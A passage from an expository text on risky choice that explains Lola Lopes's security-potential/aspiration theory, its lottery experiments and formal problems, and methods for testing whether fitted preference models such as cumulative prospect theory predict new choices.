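The two factors can favour different choices in farming. Subsistence farmers commonly plant enough food for the household first and use only the remaining land for cash crops, which pay more on average but fail more often. Yet Lopes cites work by Howard Kunreuther and Gavin Wright showing that the poorest farmers sometimes give as large a share of their land to cash crops as the richest do. She attributes this to necessity, since if food crops cannot feed the family even in a good year, the risky crop may offer the only chance of surviving.

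Letting aspirations depend on the available options makes the theory realistic but also hard to refute, unless the analyst specifies in advance the aspiration or at least a rule for deriving it from the options.

### Lotteries with 100 tickets

Most experiments on risk used gambles with two outcomes, one of which was often nothing. Lopes thought that real risks, such as investments, usually have many possible outcomes, so she showed people lotteries with 100 tickets each, drawn as rows of tally marks beside the prizes. All had a mean prize of about $100, so they differed only in how they spread the money over the tickets.

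The table describes six of these lotteries and adds a sure $100 for comparison. The percentages, calculated from her ticket counts, are the shares of the total prize money that go to the ten worst tickets and to the ten best.

| Lottery | Tickets | Ten worst | Ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | every ticket pays $100 | 10% | 10% |
| Riskless | 31 pay $70, with fewer at each higher prize, up to one that pays $200 | 7% | 17% |
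| Short shot | 31 pay $130, with fewer at each lower prize, down to one that pays nothing | 3% | 13% |
| Peaked | from nothing to $200, with most near $100 | 3% | 17% |
| Rectangular | five at each of 20 prizes from nothing to $200 | 0.5% | 19% |
| Bimodal | from nothing to $200, with most near the two ends | 0% | 20% |
| Long shot | 31 pay nothing and 22 pay $49, with fewer at each higher prize, up to one that pays $439 | 0% | 34% |

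A Lorenz curve, the measure of inequality that Gul and Pesendorfer use, shows what share of the prize money goes to the worst 1% of tickets, the worst 2%, and so on up to all of them. For a sure $100 the curve is a straight diagonal, because the worst 10% of tickets get 10% of the money and the worst half get half. Unequal prizes make the curve sag below the diagonal. The long shot's curve stays at zero for the first 31 tickets and climbs steeply at the end.

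Someone who seeks security should prefer a lottery whose curve stays close to the diagonal at the low end. Someone who seeks potential should prefer one whose curve lies far from the diagonal at the high end, since a few large prizes produce that shape. The two rules favour different options for most pairs of lotteries, with the short shot suiting the person who seeks security and the long shot suiting the person who seeks potential.

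The curves of the riskless lottery and the short shot cross. The riskless lottery has both a higher minimum ($70 compared with nothing) and a higher maximum ($200 compared with $130), so people of both types should choose it. When Lopes turned the prizes into losses, the short shot became better at both ends, with possible losses from nothing to $130, compared with $70 to $200 for the riskless lottery. One cautious participant and one bold participant both chose the riskless lottery for gains and the short shot for losses.

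Other theories describe a lottery's shape by its variance and skewness. Lopes doubted that people can judge variance by eye when lotteries are skewed in different ways. She claimed only that Lorenz curves show what people attend to, not that people draw them in their heads. The curves can be compared directly only when the lotteries have the same mean, so other choices require a numerical index of security or potential.

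### What people chose and why

In experiments that Lopes published in 1984, participants saw the lotteries in pairs and said which they would rather play. She grouped the participants by how often they took a sure thing when offered one. Those who took it at least eight times out of ten ranked the lotteries almost exactly as the low ends of the curves predict. Those who took it three times or fewer mostly ranked them as the high ends predict.

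However, the cautious group's choices are not evidence for her theory over expected utility. If two lotteries have the same mean and one curve never falls below the other, every agent with a strictly concave utility function prefers the lottery with the higher curve. A square-root utility function therefore predicts much the same ranking as a concern for security.

Judgements of riskiness are more distinctive, since utility theory makes no prediction about them. Other participants said which lottery in each pair was riskier, and they nearly always named the one whose curve lay further from the diagonal at the low end. The exceptions were comparisons of riskless lotteries with short shots, on which people split about evenly. Lopes then asked which lottery it would be riskier to pay $100 for. Nearly everyone now named the riskless lottery over the short shot, while judgements of the other pairs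 hardly changed. This makes sense because 53 tickets in the riskless lottery pay $85 or less, while only 32 in the short shot pay $86 or less.

Lopes concluded that people had been using different aspiration levels until the price gave them a common one. This result fits poorly with the experiment by Sokołowska and colleagues, in which a higher target changed people's choices of shares but barely changed their ratings of risk. One possible explanation is that someone who pays $100 loses money on any smaller prize, whereas missing a hoped-for return of 20% is not in itself a loss.

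In a separate study, 14 graduate students wrote down their reasons as they chose. Those who preferred the short shot to the long shot wrote about having, in one student's words, "greater chances of winning a little something", while those who preferred the long shot wrote about its top prizes. Both groups wrote about the chance of getting a certain amount or more, which is the decumulative probability that rank-dependent theories use. Lopes collected the reasons on the spot because people often misremember why they made a choice, but these reasons may still be justifications, and 14 graduate students are a small sample for generalising about how people think.

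People hesitated more over losses. One student choosing between two loss lotteries wrote, "I go back and forth on this". The woman whose standard had risen from $70 to $100 was also inconsistent about losses. She chose the short shot over the long shot because the long shot's losses could run too high, but accepted the long shot when the alternative was a sure loss of $100. Lopes took such conflicts as a sign that something besides the shape of the Lorenz curve influenced people's choices.

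### Multiplying security by the chance of success

Lopes's 1986 model gives each lottery a security score from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by the chance of reaching the aspiration level. She chose multiplication because she thought people reject a lottery that does badly on either measure. The table shows the model for a cautious person who hopes to win at least $50 or, in lotteries with losses, to lose no more than $50.

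| Lottery | Security, gains | Chance of winning $50 or more | Product | Security, losses | Chance of losing $50 or less | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Riskless | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.830 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Short shot | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.522 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| Peaked | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.522 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.058 |
| Rectangular | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.248 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
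| Bimodal | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.068 |
| Long shot | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.000 |

For gains, lotteries that put more money on their worst tickets are also more likely to pay at least $50. The correlation between the two columns is 0.97, so the products fall steadily from the sure thing to the long shot.

For losses, the factors conflict. A sure loss of $100 is the most secure option because nothing worse can happen, but it also rules out losing $50 or less. The long shot gives the best chance of a small loss, 53%, but it could lose $439. The correlation is now −0.91, and the products are highest in the middle of the list, where a lottery offers some security and some hope of a small loss.

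A person who seeks potential faces the opposite conflict. Lopes assumes that this person hopes to win at least $80 or to lose no more than $20. Potential and the chance of success then conflict for gains (a correlation of −0.97) and agree for losses (0.92). Lopes made up the values behind all four correlations to illustrate the theory.

Sandra Schneider and Lopes ran the test with undergraduates. They asked a large group to choose between a sure thing and a gamble in five pairs, and picked 30 who always took the sure thing and 30 who took the gamble at least four times. These 60 students then chose among ten lotteries, once as gains and once as losses. For gains, the cautious students' preferences fell almost steadily from the sure thing to the long shots. For losses, they liked the middle of the range best and disliked both extremes. The bold students' preferences rose steadily towards the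 long shots for losses and followed no simple order for gains.

A utility function that bends the same way at all levels of loss cannot produce the cautious students' pattern. If it flattens, the sure loss should be the most popular option, and if it steepens, the long shot should be. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a second influence on choice, but weaker evidence for multiplication, because a flattening utility function with a jump at a loss of $50 can also favour the middle of the range. The model was also wrong on some details. Both groups liked the riskless lottery for gains more than it predicted, and the bold students liked the long shot for losses less than it predicted.

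Multiplying the scores also makes the ranking depend on where zero is set, and Lopes gave a security score of zero to the least secure lottery on her list. In the table, the cautious person prefers the bimodal loss lottery (0.068) to the peaked one (0.058). If the analyst removes the long shot and resets the scale so that the bimodal lottery scores zero, the preference reverses, although neither lottery has changed. The theory needed a measure of security that depended only on the lottery being scored.

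### The weighting function of 1999

Lopes and Gregg Oden supplied such a measure in 1999, in *The role of aspiration level in risky choice*, which also reported that the theory fitted choices better than cumulative prospect theory did. The first criterion, SP, is rank-dependent utility with a weighting function h that has a part for security and a part for potential:

h(D) = k × D^(a+1) + (1 − k) × [1 − (1 − D)^(b+1)].

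Here D is a decumulative probability, the chance of getting a given amount or more. The share given to security is k, from 0 to 1, and a and b set the strength of the two motives. The table shows how three kinds of agent weight D when it is 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Agent | h(0.1) | h(0.5) | h(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security only (k = 1, a = 1) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Potential only (k = 0, b = 1) | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
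| Both equally (k = 0.5, a = b = 2) | 0.136 | 0.5 | 0.864 |

If the agent has only the security motive and a is 1, the function is D², the same squared weighting that made Buchak's job-seeker turn down the start-up. The agent with both motives gives a 10% chance more weight than its probability and a 90% chance less. It therefore overweights the best and worst outcomes, as the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did. But if a and b are both 1 and k is 0.5, the two motives cancel out and h(D) = D.

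The second criterion, A, is the probability of reaching the aspiration level, and it is all that distinguishes SP/A theory from rank-dependent utility. Rieger (2010), in *SP/A and CPT*, shows that SP/A theory and cumulative prospect theory are mathematically very similar in a suitable framework, despite their different psychological principles. Accurate predictions from the SP/A formula would therefore not prove that hope and fear produce the choices.

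### One cautious agent, three different choices

Combining the 1999 criteria with the 1986 product rule shows how much the aspiration level matters. Suppose an agent can choose among three lotteries, each with a mean of $100: a sure $100, an even chance of $200 or nothing, and a 10% chance of $1,000 with nothing otherwise. The agent squares decumulative probabilities, so it seeks only security, and it values money at face value.

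Its SP values are 100 for the sure sum, 0.5² × 200 = 50 for the even chance and 0.1² × 1,000 = 10 for the 10% chance. The table shows each value multiplied by the chance of reaching the aspiration level.

| Aspiration level | Sure $100 | Even chance of $200 | 10% chance of $1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | sure $100 |
| $150 | 100 × 0 = 0 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | even chance of $200 |
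| $500 | 100 × 0 = 0 | 50 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 10% chance of $1,000 |

The agent's disposition is the same in every row, and SP always ranks the sure $100 first and the 10% chance last. An observer who saw only the last row might still think the agent prefers long shots.

The product rule can produce extreme preferences near the aspiration level. With an aspiration of $150, a sure $149 scores zero, so the agent prefers a one-in-a-million chance of $150. This might suit someone who faces ruin below $150, but it is odd when the aspiration is only a hope. The rule also cannot rank sure amounts that all fall short of the aspiration. With an aspiration of $100, a sure $90 and a sure $50 both score zero, so the rule gives the agent no reason to take the larger sum. Breaking ties by SP would fix the second problem but not the first.

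### The product rule and independence

Maximising the probability of reaching a fixed aspiration satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, because that probability is the expected value of a utility function with a single step. Lopes wrote that maximising it violates the axioms, which is a mistake. Maximising the product of this probability and another criterion does violate them, even if the agent has no special concern for the worst or best outcomes.

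For example, suppose SP is plain expected value and the aspiration is $100. A sure $100 has an expected value of 100 and always reaches the aspiration, so it scores 100 × 1 = 100. An even chance of $380 or nothing has an expected value of 190 and reaches the aspiration half the time, so it scores 190 × 0.5 = 95. The agent therefore prefers the sure $100.

If a coin toss decides which of the two options the agent gets, the agent has a 50% chance of $100, a 25% chance of $380 and a 25% chance of nothing. The expected value is 145 and the chance of at least $100 is 75%, so the toss scores 145 × 0.75 = 108.75. The agent prefers the toss to either option on its own.

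This violates independence. Mixing the sure $100 with itself at even odds leaves a sure $100, and mixing the gamble with the sure $100 at even odds gives the coin toss. Since the agent prefers the sure $100 to the gamble, it should also prefer the sure $100 to the coin toss.

The cause is the multiplication. If p is the chance of ending up with the gamble instead of the sure sum, the expected value is 100 + 90p and the chance of success is 1 − 0.5p. Each is linear in p, but their product is

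100 + 40p − 45p²,

which rises at first and then falls. It peaks at about 108.9 when p is 4/9. Starting from the sure sum, a small chance of the gamble adds a lot of expected value while success remains nearly certain. As p grows, each further increase puts a larger expected value at risk of failure.

This preference for mixing also exposes the agent to a money pump. Suppose the aspiration is $90, which leaves the three scores above unchanged, and the agent already has $100. It will pay $1 to swap the $100 for the coin toss, which still scores 108 after the fee. If the coin gives it the gamble, it will pay another $1 to return to the sure sum, because a sure $98 scores 98 and the gamble scores 94.5 after the first fee. It ends with $98 or $99 instead of the $100 it could have kept. As with other violations of independence, an agent can avoid the loss if it foresees its second trade or can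 keep to a plan.

### Adding, mixing and setting a minimum

A modeller can keep Lopes's two factors but combine them differently. An agent that maximises expected value plus b times the chance of success is still an expected utility maximiser, so it satisfies independence. If it replaces expected value with a weighted SP, it violates independence, but only because of the weighting.

Adding instead of multiplying also changes what the agent does when it is very unlikely to reach its aspiration. Take the three lotteries with a mean of $100 again, with squared weights and b equal to 200. With an aspiration of $50, the agent takes the sure $100. With an aspiration of $150, it takes the even chance of $200, which scores 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 150, compared with 100 for the sure sum. With an aspiration of $500, the 10% chance scores 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 30, so the agent gives up on its goal and takes the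 sure $100. Under the product rule, the agent pursues the distant goal however poor the odds, so choices with distant goals are good for distinguishing the two rules.

León and Gambara (1992), in *Actitud hacia el riesgo*, tested an additive version of Lopes's theory with psychology students in Madrid. They simplified the lotteries to 20 tickets and five prizes. They first measured each student's disposition with lotteries that all had a mean of 2,000 pesetas. Two weeks later, 54 of the students chose among lotteries in two new sets. To raise the students' aspirations, the riskier lotteries in these sets had higher means, up to 4,000 pesetas in one set and 6,000 in the other. The earlier measure correlated at 0.68 and 0.66 with how riskily the students chose in the new sets, so their dispositions were fairly stable.

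León and Gambara fitted their model to one round of answers and tested it on a second round of the same choices. The model correctly classified students into one of three categories, from cautious to strongly risk-seeking, in 66.7% of cases. A statistical test found no sign of an interaction between the factors. But the model predicts how risky a student's choices are overall, not which lottery the student picks, so it does not show how people combine the two factors within a single choice. Raising the means of the riskier lotteries also gave everyone a good reason to choose them, whatever their aspirations.

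*Dual Criteria Decisions* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2012) instead uses a statistical mixture model, in which one criterion accounts for some choices and the other for the rest, in proportions estimated from the data. An earlier version (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) applied the model to a natural experiment in which people made a series of choices with a few very large prizes. Income thresholds clearly played a part in those choices, but the data did not rule out a role for utility or probability weighting. This supports Lopes's claim that one criterion is not enough, although her model differs in that both factors bear on every choice.

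A further possibility is to treat the aspiration as a minimum requirement. In *Hope, Fear, and Aspiration* (He, 2010), an investor maximises a rank-dependent value subject to the condition

P(X ≥ A) ≥ α,

where X is the investor's final wealth, A is the aspiration level and α is the required chance of reaching it. With the same three lotteries and squared weights, a required chance of 10% leads to the same choices as the product rule at all three aspiration levels. If the required chance is 40%, no lottery qualifies when the aspiration is $500, and the rule gives no answer until the investor lowers one of the two numbers.

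The investors in He's model can buy any pattern of payoffs they can afford, instead of picking from a short list. The published paper, *Hope, fear, and aspirations* (2013), shows what they buy. If their fear is strong, meaning they put enough weight on the worst outcomes, they guarantee themselves a minimum final wealth. More hope leads them to seek larger payoffs in the best states of the market. If their aspiration is very high, they choose payoffs like those of a lottery ticket, because only a gamble gives them the required chance of reaching that level.

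## How to test whether inferred preferences predict new choices

SP/A theory can fit almost any set of observed choices if the modeller is free to set the aspiration level, the strength of each motive and the rule for combining them. Rival theories also have adjustable parameters, so a close fit to observed choices is weak evidence for any of them. A better test is to estimate a theory's parameters from some of an agent's choices and use them to predict the held-out choices. The researcher needs lotteries for which the theories predict different choices, a rule that converts the values a theory assigns to lotteries into choice probabilities, and a way to score the predictions against both a crude guess and the best possible prediction.

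### Lotteries on which the theories disagree

Suppose one agent has the utility function √x and does not weight probabilities, while another values money at face value and squares decumulative probabilities. A gamble pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise. The first agent's expected utility is p√x, so its certainty equivalent is (p√x)² = p²x. The second agent's certainty equivalent is also p²x. The two agents value every single-prize gamble equally, so choices among such gambles cannot show whether an agent's caution comes from its utility function or its probability weights.

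A choice between a sure $200 and an even chance of $100 or $400 can distinguish the square-root agent from the weighting agent. The square-root agent's expected utility from the gamble is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, so its certainty equivalent is 15² = $225 and it should gamble. The weighting agent values the gamble at 100 + 0.5² × 300 = $175, so it should take the sure $200.

Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 weighted each outcome's probability separately, but it gives a gamble between two gains the same value as the cumulative version does. An experiment therefore needs lotteries with at least three outcomes to tell the two versions apart. Yet Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in the supplement to *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, point out that experiments designed to estimate the theory's parameters have generally asked for certainty equivalents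 of two-outcome lotteries.

A pair of lotteries is also a poor test if the agent hardly cares which one it gets. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, which breaks the independence axiom. An agent with the utility function x^0.78 is almost exactly indifferent in both choices, because (3,000/4,000)^0.78 ≈ 0.8. If it picks at random, its two choices will be inconsistent half the time, and it loses almost nothing. Raising the chances of $4,000 to 90% and 22.5% makes this agent clearly prefer the larger prize both times.

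Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, used this idea to design a set of 100 choices. They varied the odds so that anyone who was indifferent in one group of lottery pairs would have a clear preference in another. The 177 undergraduates could win up to $70, and the 94 MBA students up to $750. One randomly drawn choice determined each person's payment.

Even the Allais choices depend on the experiment's design. Harrison and Swarthout cite a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk that used real prizes and gave each participant only one of the two choices. Conlisk compared the two groups and found no sign of the usual pattern.

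Software can also search for informative lotteries. *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) applies such a method to expected utility, weighted expected utility and both versions of prospect theory. The method treats every possible pair of lotteries as a candidate question.

### From values to probabilities of choosing

The theories assign each lottery a value and imply that an agent always picks the one with the higher value, but people are less consistent. Stott's *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* collects eight papers in which participants answered the same questions more than once and usually reversed between 10% and 30% of their choices.

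In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, one participant could accept or refuse a gamble with a one-third chance of winning a prize and a two-thirds chance of losing 5 cents. The gamble breaks even when the prize is about 10 cents. He always refused when the prize was 7 cents or less and always accepted when it was 16 cents. He reversed his choices only between those amounts, where he accepted more often as the prize rose.

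A choice rule turns the difference in value between two options into a probability of choosing each. The most common is the logit rule, which *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) applies to expected utility and both versions of prospect theory. For options A and B,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)] / T)),

where V is the value that the theory assigns and T, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. If the values are equal, the probability is one half. As T approaches zero, the agent almost always picks the option with the higher value. As T grows, its choices approach coin tosses.

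When the square-root agent chooses between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing, the sure sum has a utility of 6.32 and the gamble an expected utility of 5. With the temperature T at 1, the agent takes the sure sum 79% of the time. With T at 0.25 it does so more than 99% of the time, and with T at 5, only 57%. T is meaningful only relative to a particular utility scale, because doubling every utility, which does not affect choices in expected utility theory, has the same effect here as halving T.

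Stott compared the logit rule with three others. The probit rule is similar but uses the bell curve. Under a constant-error rule, the agent is equally likely to make a mistake on every question, however large the difference in value. Duncan Luce's rule uses the ratio of the two values instead of their difference. Stott combined these four rules with eight value functions and eight weighting functions, and fitted all 256 versions of cumulative prospect theory to people's choices between 90 pairs of two-outcome lotteries. The best version used a power function for value, Drazen Prelec's one-parameter weighting function, and the logit rule. But the best choice for one component depended on the other two, so a researcher who changes only the choice rule may reach a different conclusion about utility or weighting.

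None of the four rules accounts for how hard the options are to compare. Suppose an agent that cares only about expected value must choose between an even chance of $100 or nothing and an even chance of $110 or $10. The second is $10 better on average and dominates the first, so the choice is obvious. The $100 gamble and a sure $40 also differ by $10 on average, but to choose between them the agent must weigh the gamble's better best case against the sure option's better worst case. The logit rule predicts the same error rate for both choices.

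*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) instead divides the difference in expected value by a distance between the two lotteries' cumulative distributions. If the distance is the area between the two curves, the result is 10/10 = 1 for the dominated pair and 10/50 = 0.2 for the other, so the rule predicts few mistakes on the first pair and many on the second. Without this kind of correction, a researcher may mistake errors on hard comparisons for a risk preference.

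### When greater caution looks like indifference

The logit rule has a more serious flaw when combined with a standard utility function. As risk aversion rises, the difference in expected utility between two lotteries can shrink towards zero, and the rule then treats an extremely cautious agent as if it had almost no preference between them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, attribute the discovery of this flaw to the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester.

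The table shows the problem for a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or $10. The utility function is −e^(−ax), where a is absolute risk aversion, and T is fixed at 0.1.

| Risk aversion (a) | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Predicted share of sure choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $45 | 42% |
| 0.03 | $31 | 72% |
| 0.07 | $20 | 87% |
| 0.2 | $13 | 66% |
| 0.5 | $11 | 51% |

The agent in the last row values the gamble at $11, yet the rule predicts it will turn down a sure $40 about half the time. If an agent takes the sure $40 in 70% of its choices, its risk aversion could be about 0.03 or nearly 0.2, and we can't tell which from this question alone.

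One remedy is to use certainty equivalents instead of utilities in the choice rule. In the table, the sure $40 minus the gamble's certainty equivalent rises steadily from −$5 to $29, so the predicted share of sure choices rises too. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by choosing a utility formula in which the difference between two options changes linearly with risk aversion. A third approach lets the agent's risk aversion vary randomly between choices and assumes the agent makes no mistakes given its risk aversion at the time.

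### Fitting, holding out and scoring

Once a theory has a choice rule, it assigns a probability to every choice an agent could make. Researchers usually estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. They can then fix those values and predict the held-out choices.

If an agent chooses between the same pair of options more than once, all of those choices should go into the same set, whether for fitting or testing. Otherwise, the theory only has to reproduce a choice it has already fitted. When data are scarce, a researcher can divide the pairs into five groups, fit the theory to four, predict the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test once.

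Accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of held-out choices in which the agent picked the option that the theory gave the highest probability. It doesn't measure how confident the predictions were. Suppose two theories each predict three choices out of four correctly, but one gives its predicted option a 60% chance every time and the other gives it 99%. They have the same accuracy, even though the second gave a 99% chance to an option the agent didn't pick.

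Log loss takes into account how confident a theory's predictions are. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the theory gave to the option the agent chose, and lower is better. The cautious theory scores 0.61 and the confident one 1.16. A theory that always gives each option a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, which is better than the confident theory's score.

### Predictive completeness

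A prediction score is hard to interpret without a simple baseline and an estimate of the best score any method could achieve. The baseline might predict that the agent always takes the lottery with the higher expected value. The upper limit depends on how consistently the agent chooses. Suppose an agent reverses 10% of its answers when it sees the same questions again. If each answer is an independent draw with the same chance of matching the agent's usual choice, the agent picks its usual option about 95% of the time. If it reverses 30%, it does so about 82% of the time. A theory that makes one fixed prediction for each question cannot be more accurate than that.

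Predictive completeness is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a theory achieves:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

If the baseline has an error rate of 0.35, the theory 0.22 and the best achievable prediction 0.15, completeness is (0.35 − 0.22)/(0.35 − 0.15) = 65%. The theory achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement over the baseline, but still mispredicts 22% of choices.

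Completeness depends on the baseline. If a better simple rule has an error of 0.25, the same theory's completeness falls to 0.03/0.10 = 30%. It also depends on the lotteries, because any theory can add little when an experiment is full of easy questions. The lowest achievable error usually has to be estimated too, either from repeated choices or with a flexible machine-learning program trained on a very large number of choices. A program trained on too little data will make this error look higher than it is, which overstates the theory's completeness.

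### Flexibility and parameter recovery

A theory with more parameters can always fit known choices at least as well as a simpler theory that it contains as a special case. Some of the improvement will come from matching random errors that will not recur, which researchers can detect directly by testing the theory on held-out choices. When they have too few choices to set any aside, they usually apply a penalty for each parameter instead. Under the Bayesian information criterion, the penalty in units of log-likelihood is half the natural logarithm of the number of choices, or about 2.3 for a person who makes 100 choices. For that person, a weighting function with two parameters must therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than 4.6 for the criterion to favour including it.

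At the other extreme, the priority heuristic has no parameters to fit. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) used the following version to predict choices between gambles:

1. If one option's expected value is more than twice the other's, choose it.
2. Otherwise compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by more than a tenth of the largest outcome, rounded to a convenient number, choose the option with the better one.
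3. If they do not, compare the chances of those worst outcomes. If these differ by more than 10 percentage points, choose the option with the smaller chance.
4. If they do not, compare the best outcomes in the same way as the worst.

In the choice between the sure $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000, the threshold is $500 and the worst outcomes differ by $3,000, so the heuristic picks the sure sum. In the choice between the 25% chance of $3,000 and the 20% chance of $4,000, the worst outcomes are equal and their probabilities differ by only 5 points, but the best outcomes differ by $1,000, so it picks the $4,000. The heuristic therefore reproduces the common violation of independence without any estimation. But whoever set its thresholds may have already known about such choices, so its success on these well-known examples is less impressive than success on new ones.

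A theory may predict well even if its parameter estimates are unreliable. Parameter recovery tests whether the experiment can produce reliable estimates. The researcher simulates an agent with known parameters choosing among the experiment's lotteries, fits the theory to those choices, and checks whether the estimates match the known values. If they do not, the experiment cannot measure those parameters, even in an agent that follows the theory exactly.

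Choices among gambles with a single prize cannot separate the curvature of an agent's utility function from its probability weighting. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise. If utility is x^α and the weighting function is p^γ, the certainty equivalent is p^(γ/α) × x, which depends on α and γ only through their ratio. An agent with α = 1 and γ = 2 underweights probabilities, one with α = 0.5 and γ = 1 weights them linearly, and one with α = 0.25 and γ = 0.5 overweights them, yet all three value every such gamble identically.

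Real data show a milder version of the same trade-off. When Harrison and Swarthout fitted expected utility to all their undergraduates' choices together, they estimated relative risk aversion at 0.45, close to the 0.5 of a square-root function. With rank-dependent utility, the curvature parameter rose to 0.70 and the weighting function became optimistic, which on its own would make an agent risk-seeking. When they required utility to be linear, the weighting function became pessimistic over most of its range. Someone who reported only the weighting function could therefore describe the same people as optimists or pessimists, depending on the form assumed for utility.

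Babula and Park criticise the common practice of using the median parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment to represent a typical person, because there may be nobody whose parameters are all close to those medians. This can happen because the median is taken separately for each parameter.

### From new lotteries to real behaviour

The easiest test of a fitted theory is whether it predicts choices between new lotteries of the same kind, with similar prizes, probabilities and wording. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (Pachur, 2018) describes cumulative prospect theory as predicting individuals' choices relatively well, but also cites contrary work by Michael Birnbaum. Passing this test shows that the parameters summarise something stable about the agent, but not that the formula is right, because several wrong formulas may make nearly identical predictions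 over a narrow range of lotteries.

Predicting choices among new kinds of lottery is a harder test of a theory's formula. A researcher can fit a theory to two-outcome gambles and predict choices among three-outcome gambles, or fit it to small prizes and predict choices over large ones. Cumulative prospect theory has had more trouble with such tests. Bernheim and Sprenger reported experimental evidence that the weight people give to an outcome does not depend on its rank, contrary to the central assumption of both cumulative prospect theory and rank-dependent utility. Kellen, Steiner and colleagues (2020) observe in *Modeling choice paradoxes under risk* that cumulative prospect theory has kept its status despite a growing number of choice patterns that contradict it.

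Predicting choices under new wording is harder still, because the agent may treat two descriptions of the same money as different problems. An experimenter can give the agent $35 and offer either $15 more for sure or an even chance of winning another $35. Or she can give it $70 and offer either a sure loss of $20 or an even chance of losing $35. In both cases the agent chooses between ending with $50 and an even chance of ending with $35 or $70, so theories that consider only final amounts predict the same choice. Cumulative prospect theory with its 1992 median parameters predicts the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second, but only if the agent takes the money it has just received as its reference point.

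Predicting behaviour outside the experiment is the most demanding test, since the stakes, the odds and the agent's aims may change at once. In people, experimental measures have predicted such behaviour poorly. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, which included behavioural tasks (such as choices between gambles), questionnaires, and reports of activities such as smoking and gambling. The questionnaires and reported activities tended to agree with each other, but the behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with either of them, and even with one another.

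A weak correlation between lottery choices and smoking means that a formula can predict held-out lotteries accurately and still be little help in predicting which mortgage someone will choose or whether they will ride a motorcycle. It does not prove that people lack stable attitudes to risk, because a short lottery task measures each person's attitude with a lot of noise, and smoking also depends on habit, income and beliefs about health.

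### SP/A theory against cumulative prospect theory

In *The role of aspiration level in risky choice* (1999), Lopes and Gregg Oden ran two experiments to compare how well SP/A theory and cumulative prospect theory accounted for the same choices. In the first experiment, SP/A theory with six parameters did better. Lopes and Oden assumed that utility was linear, though they thought it probably flattens slightly, with an effect too small to matter unless the prizes are huge. The weighting function and the aspiration level therefore had to account for all of the participants' caution.

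This result supports adding an aspiration level to a weighting function. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because fitting existing choices is easier than forecasting new ones. The conclusion also depends heavily on which theories are compared. Fennema and Wakker (1997), in *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, re-analysed some of Lopes's earlier experiments and found that they favoured cumulative prospect theory over the original version.

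The British television show *Deal or No Deal* provided a test with much larger sums. Each contestant owns one of 22 sealed boxes, which hold prizes from 1 penny to £250,000. In each round the contestant opens some of the other boxes, ruling out the prizes inside, and a "banker" then offers a sure sum for the contestant's own box. The offers are about 15% of the average remaining prize early on and rise to about 73% by the sixth round.

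Andersen and colleagues analysed 2,317 decisions by 461 contestants. Each decision was more than a choice between a sure sum and a lottery, because a contestant who refused an offer might get a better one later. They therefore calculated what a contestant with given parameters would do in every possible later round, and worked back to the present decision. In their mixture model, the aspiration criterion received 65% of the weight and the SP criterion the rest. When they added expected utility with constant relative risk aversion as a third possibility, it accounted for only 6.3% of choices.

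The aspiration criterion in this model is not a sharp target, so these figures are weaker support for aspiration levels than they may seem. Andersen and colleagues let each prize satisfy the contestant to some degree between 0 and 1, and averaged those degrees, weighted by the probabilities of the prizes. An average of this kind is an expected utility, with the degree of satisfaction as the utility function. The model could have produced a sudden step at some prize, but the estimated degree rises smoothly, reaching one half at about £44,000. So the 65% shows that a second criterion improves the fit, but it does not show that contestants were aiming at a particular sum or that they violated the independence axiom.

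*Deal or No Deal?*, a thesis on the same game show and related experiments, reaches a different conclusion from similar evidence. It finds the contestants' choices hard to reconcile with expected utility theory and interprets them as support for theories with a reference point. Both analyses fit their theories to decisions made on the show. A much harder test would have been to predict those decisions using parameters estimated from ordinary lottery choices.

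### Do losses need a separate theory?

Harrison and Swarthout compared cumulative prospect theory with expected utility, rank-dependent utility and two other theories. Of their 100 lottery pairs, 16 offered only losses and 16 mixed gains with losses. Participants received enough money at the start to cover any loss.

The table gives the results of fitting one set of parameters to all the undergraduates. The hit rate is the share of choices that the fitted model classified correctly. A log-likelihood closer to zero indicates a better fit.

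| Theory | Hit rate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 71% | −10,818 |
| Rank-dependent utility | 73% | −10,456 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 76% | −10,936 |

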